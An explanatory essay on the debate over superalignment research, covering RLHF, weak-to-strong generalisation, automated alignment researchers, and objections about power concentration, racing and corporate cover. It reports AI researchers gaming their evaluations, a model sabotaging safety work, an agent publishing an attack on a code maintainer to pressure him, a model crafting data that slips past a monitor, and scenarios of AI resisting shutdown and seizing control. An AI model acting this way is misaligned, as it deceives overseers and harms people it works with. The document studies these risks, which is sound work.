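# Arguments for and against superalignment research

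## What superalignment research is and what the two sides claim

Superalignment research is technical work on getting AI systems that are far more capable than people to do what people intend. The term dates from July 2023, when OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, set up a team with that name. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, but other companies and universities work on the same problem. Supporters say the work is necessary if anyone is going to build such systems. Critics say that success would give great power to whoever commands the systems, that safer-looking AI speeds up the race to build more of it, and that companies use the research to excuse their part in that race. Several of these critics fear superintelligence as much as the supporters do, but disagree with them about whether this research reduces the danger.

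Superintelligence means AI that is much more capable than the best humans at almost all intellectual work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* similarly defines it as AI that far outperforms any expert at every mental task where that is possible, which excludes tasks like tic-tac-toe.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what someone intends, and writers differ over whose intentions count. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) uses the developer's, because companies limit what users can get a chatbot to do. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the researcher Paul Christiano instead calls an AI aligned when it is trying to do what its operator wants. This definition covers the AI's motives but not its skill. An assistant who buys apples, wrongly believing that their employer prefers them to oranges, is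 still aligned. Superalignment is the alignment of superintelligence, whose work people can no longer check directly.

### Why checking matters

Companies correct chatbots largely by having people judge their answers, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the method step by step. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Further training adjusts the chatbot to raise the average of r(x, y) − β·D, where D measures how far the chatbot has drifted from its earlier version and β sets how heavily the drift counts. If raters prefer well-written wrong answers, r rewards those answers and training produces more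 of them.

A chatbot's developer can often fix this because a rater can look up a date or run a short program. Huang and colleagues argue that this fix fails for superintelligence because the tasks become too complex for experts to label reliably and the model becomes better at them than the experts. The experts then cannot find the model's flaws or tell which of two answers is better. Huang and colleagues therefore define superalignment as learning at scale from error-ridden labels under those two conditions.

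A system that can tell what its overseers miss could exploit the gap, which would be worse than making random errors. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) says in a footnote that models at the time could not successfully detect and undermine supervision during training, but that this might change. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) lists deception, concealment and persuasion among the ways a superintelligence might escape oversight. Failure may also be permanent. A company can patch a chatbot after a bad answer, but it may be unable to reverse what Carlsmith calls a loss of control, in which AI systems resist shutdown, misrepresent their abilities and seize resources on such a scale that they become the dominant actors on the planet.

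### The main lines of work

Four kinds of research make up most of the field. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker model stands in for the human supervisor and trains a stronger one, and researchers measure how much of its ability the stronger model still shows despite the flawed training. In AI-assisted oversight, also called scalable oversight, AI systems help people judge other systems' work by splitting a task into parts, writing critiques or debating each other before a human judge. Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal computations for signs of problems that its answers do not reveal. Automated alignment research would use AI to do the research itself. OpenAI planned to build a roughly human-level AI alignment researcher and then use vast computing power to scale up its work.

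### Intent and value

OpenAI asked its team, "How do we ensure AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent?" but did not specify which human's intent. Huang and colleagues write about human values instead, which are a different target. Under intent alignment, an AI does whatever its principal wants, where the principal is the person or organisation whose wishes it follows. Under value alignment, it acts on good or widely shared values, even against its principal's orders.

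Suppose a president who has lost an election orders an AI system to plan the arrest of the judges who certified the result. A system with perfect intent alignment to the president would write the plan, while a value-aligned system would refuse.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, addresses orders of this kind in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document it uses in training. The constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic. Anthropic also wants Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, even to prevent a worse harm, so Claude may decline an order but may not fight the people who oversee it.

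People can disagree about who counts as the principal. *Alignment to Evil* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and the US military over whether the company may forbid the military to use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

*Conflating value alignment and intent alignment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, predicts that developers will choose to build obedient AI systems. An obedient system needs only a rough grasp of its instructions, and the person it obeys can tell it to explain itself or shut down while people fix their mistakes. The people in charge of AI projects also prefer their own values to humanity's average. The essay describes the resulting control by fallible, selfish humans as a huge downside. A technique that instils good values could probably instil obedience too, so researchers trying to give AI good values cannot be sure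 that developers will not use their work to make it obedient.

### The arguments as premises

The case for the research runs as follows.

1. Some company or government will probably build superintelligence, perhaps within years.
2. A superintelligence that does not do what people intend could take control from humanity or destroy it.
3. Training that relies on human judgement will stop working once people cannot judge the output.
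4. Research that starts now can find methods that will still work.

OpenAI asserted the first three in 2023 and said it was optimistic about the fourth, without guaranteeing it. In *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025) argue against waiting until superintelligence exists. They want researchers to improve competence (what a system can do) and conformity (how well it keeps to human values) in parallel. A critic worried about racing would object to pairing the two.

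The power objection grants that the research works.

5. The research will succeed, and superintelligence will do what its principal wants.
6. The principal will be a small group, such as a company's leaders or the rulers of a state.
7. Obedient AI will let that group act without the soldiers, officials and employees whose refusal has limited rulers until now.
8. The harm from that power will outweigh the harm that the research prevents.

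The technical goal does not exclude this outcome. Carlsmith defines solving the alignment problem as gaining safe access to superintelligence's main benefits, and notes that a totalitarian regime that used its superintelligence badly would still meet the definition. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* concludes that the risk rises if researchers learn to make AI obey before they learn to align it with democratically determined values. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, goes further, arguing that a future shaped by the wrong people's wishes could be worse than annihilation. Premise 8 does not depend on a claim that extreme, but it does require comparing two very large harms.

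The racing objection concerns what developers do in response to progress.

9. Progress in alignment makes AI more useful, and persuades developers, investors and governments that they can manage more capable AI.
10. They respond by building and releasing more capable systems sooner.
11. The danger this adds outweighs the danger that the research removes.

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, accepts that alignment researchers reduce some risks but argues that they also make superintelligence far easier to develop commercially. His version of premise 11 also depends on the claim that the basic danger is the power these machines provide, no matter who uses it. A machine with enough biological knowledge to cure diseases also has enough to create them. Armies or criminals can adapt the techniques used to make a well-behaved model and build one without its restraints.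 Someone who thinks that rogue AI is the main danger, and that alignment would prevent it, has much less reason to accept premise 11.

The cover objection concerns what companies say about the work.

12. Companies point to alignment research as a reason to let them build superintelligence.
13. The public, lawmakers and employees accept that reason and hold back from demanding limits.
14. The research does not make superintelligence safe enough to justify their trust.

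Nielsen also makes a version of this charge, arguing that companies use partial truths to manufacture the belief that alignment matters most for safety. The objection does not require anyone to lie, because sincere researchers can serve as cover if their presence reassures people who would otherwise ask for more.

### Four ways for alignment work to backfire

Some supporters take these worries seriously. Guest and colleagues, writing for governments and foundations that might fund alignment, describe four ways in which such efforts could increase large-scale risks:

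- Relative progress: the work speeds up AI capabilities more than it speeds up safeguards.
- False sense of security: people wrongly conclude that the risks are low and skip precautions.
- Dangerous valley: a system becomes safe enough for its developer to deploy but stays too dangerous for society to benefit.
- Bad principal: the person or organisation that the system obeys wants to misuse it.

The bad principal problem is the power objection on a smaller scale. Relative progress and the dangerous valley both support the racing objection, and the cover objection is that companies exploit a false sense of security. Guest and colleagues list the four problems roughly in order of expected harm, though they did not rank them rigorously. They put the bad principal problem last, whereas critics who press the power objection would put it first.

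The paper still calls alignment efforts "extremely valuable" and a priority for many actors. This judgement depends on the expectation that funders and governments can keep the four problems small enough, and the paper doesn't support it with an estimate of the benefits and harms.

### What each objection assumes

The three objections apply under different conditions. The power objection applies only if the research succeeds, since nobody can rule through a superintelligence that ignores orders. The racing objection requires only that people believe the research will succeed, and good results with present chatbots may be enough to convince them. The cover objection is strongest if the research fails, because the public will then have given up other protections for nothing.

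A critic therefore cannot fully assert all three objections about the same outcome. If the methods work, the companies' assurances about control are largely true and premise 14 weakens, while if they fail, premise 5 is false. A critic who is unsure whether they will work can still hold all three by weighting each harm by its probability. If p is the chance of success, the harm from concentrated power has weight p, the harm from misplaced trust has weight roughly 1 − p, and the harm from racing counts either way. These weights are approximate because the methods could partly succeed. For example, a method might work for the first superintelligent systems but fail for their successors, after companies had come to depend on it.

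*AI Safety a Climb to Armageddon* builds a separate argument on that possibility. It assumes that AI systems will eventually fail, that more powerful systems do more harm when they fail, and that safety measures let systems grow more powerful before they fail. On those assumptions, safety work has negative expected value. The conclusion depends heavily on the first assumption, which is the denial of the most ambitious form of premise 4.

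Supporters also make an assumption in premise 1. Carlsmith says that one way to avoid the alignment problem is never to build superintelligent agents, and he keeps that option open while preparing for a future in which companies will probably build them soon. The more able governments are to prevent this, the less necessary the research is, and the more harm is done by anything that weakens their will to prevent it.

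### What evidence could test the premises

Nobody can yet observe a superintelligence, so most of the evidence is indirect. Nielsen compares the debate to climate science in the early twentieth century, when leading scientists reached opposite conclusions because they trusted different simple models.

Measurements of AI progress, forecasts and companies' plans are evidence about the supporters' first premise, that someone will build superintelligence soon. Experiments can show whether present models deceive their overseers or resist correction, which makes the loss of control that supporters fear (premise 2) more or less plausible. To test whether human judgement fails (premise 3), researchers can give raters hard problems whose answers only the experimenters know, and count how often the raters approve a wrong answer.

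Whether new methods will work (premises 4 and 5) is harder to test, because every experiment uses a stand-in for superintelligence. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) advises researchers to list how their set-up differs from the real problem and to check whether results hold when they change the set-up's assumptions. It also warns that alignment researchers commonly prioritize usefulness today over resemblance to the future problem. Such work is weak evidence for premise 4 and is also the most likely to help companies sell their products.

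Company charters, contracts, laws and the written instructions for models show who would command an obedient superintelligence (premise 6). Historians can study how often soldiers or officials stopped coups and crackdowns by refusing to cooperate (premise 7). The record of past regimes bears on premise 8, but it can't settle how to weigh tyranny against extinction.

In the argument about racing, the history of RLHF is a direct test of whether alignment work makes AI more useful (premise 9). *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'* notes that researchers developed RLHF as a safety technique and that it became the key to ChatGPT's success as a consumer product. Formal models, laboratory experiments and the history of other safety technologies can show when people respond to lower risk by taking more risks (premise 10). Premise 11 depends on the size of the safety field relative to capabilities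 research. A commenter on *The case for stopping AI safety research* estimates that more than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, so moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up capabilities work by less than 10 per cent. The estimate assumes that the two groups are equally productive, and a single technique as influential as RLHF could invalidate it.

Investigators can test the cover objection by comparing companies' public statements with their spending and lobbying (premise 12), and by using surveys and the testimony of lawmakers and former employees to find out whether the statements changed anyone's mind (premise 13). Testing whether the trust is deserved (premise 14) requires more than a company's own opinion. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, companies that call a model aligned mean that it seems aligned to them. In 2023, OpenAI proposed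 a stricter check in which developers deliberately train misaligned models and see whether the detection methods catch them.

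## The case that superalignment is necessary, and how well its methods work so far

Supporters conclude from these premises that, before anyone builds a superintelligence, researchers have to find alignment methods that work without reliable human checking.

### The argument step by step

AI companies openly aim to build systems that can do anything a human can do, and progress may not stop there. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied alignment for two decades, would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still twenty years away. To show how quickly a machine can pass the human level, MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that went from knowing nothing about the game of Go to playing better than any person in three days. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so progress in fields without them could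 be slower. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked with OpenAI's Superalignment team, nonetheless expects a similar jump once AI systems can do AI researchers' work. In *Superalignment*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that they might then go from roughly human level to far beyond it in less than a year.

Human supervision would fail at some point as AI systems become more capable. Aschenbrenner imagines a system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented, which a human rater could not check for hidden back doors. Judging work is usually easier than producing it, which helps supervisors. A researcher who needs months to write a paper can judge someone else's in a few hours. But this advantage is limited. According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI's older models GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not reliably detect bad behaviour by the much stronger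 GPT-4.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thought in November 2025 that human reviewers could still understand what models did. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he writes that reviewers sometimes need AI help to get through a record of a model's work, but only because of its length.

The next step in the argument is that training can produce the wrong goals. A company might train a model by trial and error to run a business profitably. Lying, fraud and hacking can all be profitable, so the model may learn them unless someone notices and penalises them. MIRI's researchers think a model could end up with the wrong goals even if its rewards were exactly right. They compare training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste helped them pass on their genes until people invented junk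 food.

Hubinger has estimated the probability of three ways training could go wrong. In early 2024 he gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment. By late 2025 he had lowered this to 1 to 5 per cent, because models had grown much larger and still showed no sign of such misalignment.

He gave a 10 to 15 per cent chance to a second danger, that later training would bring out a malign persona from the many characters a model can imitate. Researchers have already seen this happen, but the personas were easy to spot because their intentions appeared in the reasoning that models write before answering. A more capable model could imitate a character that hides its intentions better.

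His highest figure, 20 to 25 per cent, was for extensive trial-and-error training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. These tasks reward a system for gathering resources and influence. A system that developed long-term goals this way would have a reason to behave well during training, so that nobody would change those goals. Training based only on results would never correct them. In late 2025, Hubinger still thought this was the most worrying danger, and said developers had not yet done enough such training to find out whether it was real. If the three dangers were independent, his 2024 figures would imply a 32 to 43 per cent chance that at least one proves catastrophic.

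A commenter on Hubinger's essay thinks this is too pessimistic, because developers can inspect a model's written reasoning and internal states as well as its results. The commenter adds that the systems built so far show that "intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimization". This is a fair reason to lower the third figure. But these systems have had little of the training that worries Hubinger, so their behavior doesn't rule out the danger.

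Engineers normally deal with failures by finding the fault and trying again. MIRI argues that developers of superintelligence won't be able to do this, for two reasons. Many of the problems don't appear in weaker systems, so developers will have to solve them on what MIRI calls the "first critical try". And a capable system with the wrong goal would treat any attempt to correct it or shut it down as an obstacle to that goal. Aschenbrenner adds that failures would also become more serious, because the failing system could be one that runs weapons rather than a chatbot that swears at a customer.

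If all this is right, the methods have to exist before superintelligence does. Kim and colleagues want the work to start now, but they acknowledge two reasons why some researchers think it is too early. The first is that nobody knows what a superintelligence will be like, so nobody can design methods to fit it. The second is that people could not supervise it reliably even if they knew what it would be like. Hubinger's way around the first problem is to study "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in a known way. Because the researchers know what is wrong with the model, they can tell whether a remedy works.

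### Is the research necessary if nobody builds superintelligence?

MIRI accepts nearly every step of this argument but rejects the usual conclusion. Its leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not act soon, and they want an international halt. They think alignment research is necessary only if the world goes on to build superintelligence, which they believe it should not do yet.

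MIRI wants the halt to last until researchers can align a superintelligence, which it thinks could take several generations. It disagrees with Aschenbrenner and Hubinger about whether the work can succeed in the time that companies are likely to allow. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would help, because very few people can tell a sound proposal from a lethal one, and researchers have strong incentives to oversell their ideas. These doubts are a good reason to put a halt first if one is achievable. But the world will still need alignment methods if no government will stop the companies, even though MIRI predicts it won't get them.

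### Would companies use the methods?

An alignment method protects people only if companies use it. When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, it promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then and gave it four years. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed this as "a real and meaningful commitment" but doubted that the plan would work. When the team ended ten months later, after a wave of resignations, its former co-leader Jan Leike said that OpenAI had severely under-resourced it and was cutting corners on safety.

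The research is still necessary if some companies ignore it, but it is worth less, because one careless company could be enough to cause the disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have a 50 per cent chance of finding a reliable method, and that if they do, there is a 50 per cent chance that every developer able to build superintelligence will use it. The research then has a 25 per cent chance of making superintelligence safe.

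### Can AI do the research?

Many supporters don't expect people to solve the whole problem themselves. Aschenbrenner thinks humanity will "muddle through" in two stages. People would first align systems only somewhat more capable than they are, using improved versions of today's methods, and then use those systems to align the next ones. He compares a person supervising a true superintelligence to a first-grader supervising someone with a doctorate. Supervising the early systems would be more like a bright high-school student supervising that person.

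Hubinger also supports this plan but thinks human researchers will still have work to do. They will have to align the AI that does the research before they can trust its results, which may mean solving some of the hard problems first. They also need to know the field well enough to set the right tasks and judge the answers. And if companies are racing, there may not be enough time to do all of this work at the end.

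Simon Lermen attacks the plan in *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* (2025), which uses "superalignment" for this narrower idea of having AI align its successors. The philosopher Will MacAskill had argued that AI would probably improve gradually enough to leave a period in which people could direct large amounts of AI labour at the problem. Lermen makes six objections:

- Progress might be sudden, and even the gradual version lasts only months or years.
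- AI will get good at capabilities research first, because success there is easier to define and check. AI systems already help to design chips and speed up calculations.
- Nobody has specified what the AI researchers would do. They could help with interpretability, but seeing that a system is plotting does not tell anyone how to build one that isn't.
- The problem may need breakthroughs of genius. Lermen compares it to digging through sand that may have bedrock underneath, where more shovels would not help.
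- Most companies would spend the period making AI more capable.
- The plan gives the people who are advancing AI a reassuring story to tell anyone who is worried.

The last of these repeats the cover objection. A related essay, *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, criticizes the companies' confidence in a technique that nobody has ever tried. It argues that by planning to have AI solve alignment, they admit that they cannot solve it themselves.

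One commenter agreed with Lermen's conclusion but thought the case would not convince supporters. A company that is serious about the plan and leads its rivals can hold back its own capabilities work, which weakens several of the objections. The commenter thought the real bottleneck was checking the research. Developers can only train an AI to produce research that experts find hard to tell from good research, and as AI gets better at hiding errors, experts take longer to find them. The commenter guessed that AI would make alignment research at most three times as fast, and could slow it down if mistakes slip through. Another commenter replied that people could check research much faster with better tools, such as detectors that flag a model's likely errors. This commenter added that if AI tends to speed up capabilities work first, that is a reason to start automating alignment now.

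The argument about checking is the most useful of these for judging the experiments, because it separates research whose results a computer can score from research whose results only an expert can judge. AI can try thousands of ideas in the first kind without using any expert's time, but progress in the second kind is limited by the time experts have to check results.

### Weak supervisors and strong models

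In 2023, OpenAI researchers including Aschenbrenner published the first well-known experiment of this kind in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on a task and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a large model on those labels and measured how well it did. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels.

Researchers summarise the result as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

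PGR = (W − S) / (C − S)

Here S is the small supervisor's score, W is the large model's score after training on the supervisor's labels, and C is the large model's score after training on correct labels. For example, if S is 60 per cent, W is 75 per cent and C is 90 per cent, then PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as it did with correct labels.

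The large models usually did better than their supervisors. With a technique that gave more weight to the large model's own confident answers, GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Aschenbrenner says the method closed some of the gap between the supervisor and the large model but "certainly not all". The method relies on the hope that a capable model already has concepts such as lawbreaking, so a weak supervisor only has to indicate the right one.

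Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes how the company gave this problem to nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026. Each copy had its own workspace, and all of them had access to a shared forum for findings and a server that returned a PGR score for every idea. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that they reached a PGR of 0.97. Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Built AI to Solve Alignment. The AI Tried to Cheat* (2026) puts the human researchers' PGR at 0.23. It also reports that the AI team worked for five days, cost $18,000 in total, and tried to game the evaluation in four ways.

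This is a large improvement, and it shows that AI can do useful alignment research when it gets quick and accurate scores. However, the server could compute those scores only because Anthropic knew the correct answers. With a real superintelligence, nobody would know them, so an AI doing this research could not use such scores to find out which of its ideas worked. The 0.97 therefore shows that the AI team nearly solved the stand-in problem, but not how much of the real problem it solved, which is still unknown.

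### Training away known faults

In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, described a larger test of whether AI could repair ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. The behaviours included deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, seeking power, and giving in to prompts designed to get round safeguards. For each one, five AI researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing their results. Each trial of a method used a single processor for about 30 minutes.

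Chen and colleagues scored a method on three to five tests of the fault. For each test they calculated how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the root, so a method scores zero if any test shows no improvement. With two tests, fractions of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5, whereas 0.9 and 0 give 0. The AI researchers never saw the test questions, and Chen and colleagues kept one more test for each fault entirely hidden.

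For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on the hidden test. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced the faults in nearly all of the open-ended conversations in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour.

To compare this with human work, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the faults. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the best AI method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. The comparison favours the AI because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of about 150 attempts. But AI runs that started from the human ideas did no better than runs in which the AI chose its own direction. An AI researcher cost about $4 an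 hour, compared with about $150 for a human.

The repairs may have had side effects. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly made a model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but their check was too coarse to catch drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten faults, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that nobody tested whether the repairs last through extensive trial-and-error training on other tasks. Hubinger worries most about that kind of training, so the study provides little evidence about his main concern.

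Chen and colleagues also came closer to the situation supporters envisage, in which an AI system aligns its successor. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet's best solution scored 65 per cent on an alignment test, using only about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 per cent. This is impressive for so few examples, but the two models were nearly equal in ability, at 156 and 158 on one index, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The result therefore provides little evidence about how well a supervisor could align a far more capable student.

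The study partly answers Lermen's third objection, since researchers can now give AI clearly specified alignment work and get results. Chen and colleagues say this applies only to faults researchers can already measure. If a more capable model has a new fault that nobody has a test for, the AI has no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capabilities where faults show up only after days of work, because each experiment then takes much longer.

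### Checking the AI researchers' work

Chen and colleagues found that their AI researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In two-thirds of these cases, the AI researcher reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, it disguised a forbidden plan or copied the format of a test. None of the attempts that involved cheating produced a method that the study reported. Chen and colleagues warn that their AI researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate does not mean that reviewers would catch a system that tried hard to hide its cheating.

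Deliberate sabotage is harder to find. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes a test in which auditors examined 11 AI safety projects that had been tampered with. The best AI auditor would rate a sabotaged project as more suspicious than a sound one about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People with AI help did slightly worse. This supports Lermen's commenter, who said that checking would be the bottleneck, and shows that adding an AI assistant does not remove it, at least with the tools of early 2026.

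In October 2026 Anthropic researchers tested the screening of training data, one of several safeguards that developers use. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned without alerting a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses. They deliberately made the test one-sided by letting Claude practise against the monitor without limit, and Claude succeeded after enough attempts.

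Anthropic never deployed the resulting models, and an attacker would normally have to get past other safeguards too. The experiment shows that harmless-looking data can teach harmful behaviour, so data that passes a monitor may still be unsafe. It does not show that a model would produce such data without instructions. The experiment is also an example of useful automated safety work, since developers can use Claude's data to improve the monitor.

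### How well behaved are present models?

Companies have made progress with the faults they can see. Versions of Claude had behaved badly in tests where they worked on their own, a problem Anthropic calls agentic misalignment. Anthropic later reduced the rate of this behaviour in its tests to zero by training a model on a small set of conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. These conversations did not resemble the tests, so good behaviour had apparently spread from one setting to another, as supporters of the generalisation approach hope it will.

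Bad behaviour can spread in the same way. Owain Evans, who studies this effect, told 80,000 Hours about an Anthropic model that learned during training to cheat on coding tasks. When researchers then had it help with real safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026), a model can learn to misbehave only in the narrow way its training data shows, but general misbehaviour fits the data better and is more stable, so training tends to produce that instead. Developers therefore cannot assume that a small fault in training will have small effects.

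Other faults remain even in released models. In summer 2026, Anthropic ran controlled simulations on models from six developers and still found agentic misalignment. Anthropic also cites a real case in which a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming tool, rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent published an article attacking him to make him change his mind.

Some faults are much less obvious. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with Evans, Claude gave the AI investment bubble a lower probability of bursting when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. Each answer looks reasonable on its own, so a user would have no reason to suspect bias. Evans considers current alignment impressive but far from reliable enough for systems that will make much more important decisions.

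Models are also becoming harder to monitor. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, published *Loss of Oversight*, in which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how people could lose the ability to audit AI systems, monitor them and investigate incidents. By December 2026, AISI had measurements, reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

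One problem is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That does not prove it behaved differently as a result. But if a model nearly always suspects a test, researchers have very few cases that show how it acts when it doesn't suspect one.

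Interpretability might help detect models that only pretend to behave well during tests. Hubinger argues that a more capable model can pretend more convincingly, but has no obvious way to avoid thinking about the fact that it is pretending. Someone who could read its internal states would then see the pretence. MIRI is less hopeful. It says that no separate part of a model is responsible for dangerous behaviour, because the abilities that make a system dangerous also make it useful. Developers who reject models with worrying thoughts might also end up with models whose worrying thoughts are harder to detect.

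Researchers have since lowered their ambitions. In 2024 Aschenbrenner had already called fully understanding how a superhuman system works a "moonshot". On 3 December 2026 Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team would focus on safety work that could produce results within 18 months, because completely explaining how a model works had proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on this method. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

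### What today's models can show about superintelligence

Tests on current models can show that a danger is real. Before researchers saw models fake good behaviour or turn hostile after learning to cheat, sceptics could reasonably treat both as speculation. Tests can also rule out weak methods, since a monitor that fails on a current model is unlikely to work on a more capable one.

It is much harder to show that a method will work on a superintelligence. MIRI compares the problem to choosing someone for a powerful office. You can't learn whether a candidate would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Similarly, a system that could take over has an option that is missing from every system researchers can safely test. The comparison is a stronger objection to behavioural tests than to interpretability, which could in principle reveal what a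 system would do with power before it has any.

Leike, the former head of OpenAI's team, makes a milder version of the same point. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him saying researchers are "still doing alignment 'on easy mode'" because models are not yet really superhuman. Hubinger agrees that the crucial problem, overseeing systems smarter than people, is still ahead. The researcher Dalrymple is more optimistic, partly because current models are better aligned than he expected, but his range for existential risk from AI still starts at 5 per cent.

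Estimates of how much work remains are rough. *How hard a problem is alignment* compares the problem with past engineering projects by person-years of effort, and places it above the steam engine but probably below the Apollo programme. Its author guesses that the work is 10 to 20 per cent done. He has become more optimistic over the past five years, but still doesn't expect researchers to finish before superintelligence arrives, and he wants the field to grow more than twice as fast. Person-years are the wrong unit, however, if Lermen is right about the bedrock.

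Researchers can get better evidence by predicting, before each new model is trained, which alignment methods will work on it and what faults it will have. Correct predictions over several generations of models would be a reason to trust their methods on the next one, especially if it were only slightly more capable. The same record would be much weaker evidence if AI research sped up as Aschenbrenner expects, because one generation could then be far more capable than the last. MIRI would add that even a perfect record comes only from systems that couldn't take over.

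## The case that obedient superintelligence would concentrate power

The power objection assumes that alignment research succeeds. It is an empirical question whether it will, who would then give the orders, and how far AI can replace the people whose refusal to obey limits rulers today. Weighing the harm from concentrated power against the harm that alignment prevents also requires moral judgement.

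### Who would give the orders

*AGI and World Government*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that a company that built the first superintelligence would by default align it either to its chief executive or to the company's formal governance. Obedience to the chief executive would probably mean autocracy. Obedience to the company's governance would be a weak safeguard, because the chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Even if the board kept control, the power would belong to the company's largest shareholders, who are probably a small fraction of society.

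Obedient superintelligence would concentrate power even if the people controlling it had good intentions. Thane Ruthenis argues in *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* that any technique that can point an AI at universal flourishing could also point it at anything else, so someone has to choose its goal. If a company's leaders tell their system to serve all of humanity, everyone may benefit, but only because those leaders decided to share. If the system then refused any new orders, the leaders would lose that power. This would protect people if the leaders later changed their minds, but nobody could correct a mistake in the original instructions.

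A commenter on *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad* conjectures that a selfish instruction is as easy to carry out as a generous one, since both require an AI that interprets people as they want to be interpreted. If so, who benefits depends on the institutions around the project rather than on the researchers' choice of technique.

### Why rulers need other people

Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a large workforce. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that this dependence spreads power through society because people can refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, for example, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Soldiers have also fired on crowds when ordered to, so this check is unreliable, but a plotter cannot know how many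 will obey. In established democracies, most soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too, which gives them another reason to stay out of a coup.

Robots and drones that obeyed one person would remove this uncertainty. They would not have to replace the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

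Civilians would also lose their leverage. *Liberty by Design* argues that a company, government or army fails today if its people leave, but an automated one could continue without them. A LessWrong essay, *Extreme power concentration*, cites the economists Acemoglu and Robinson, who explain democracy as the result of bargaining between capitalists and labour. If nobody needed their labour, workers would have little to bargain with.

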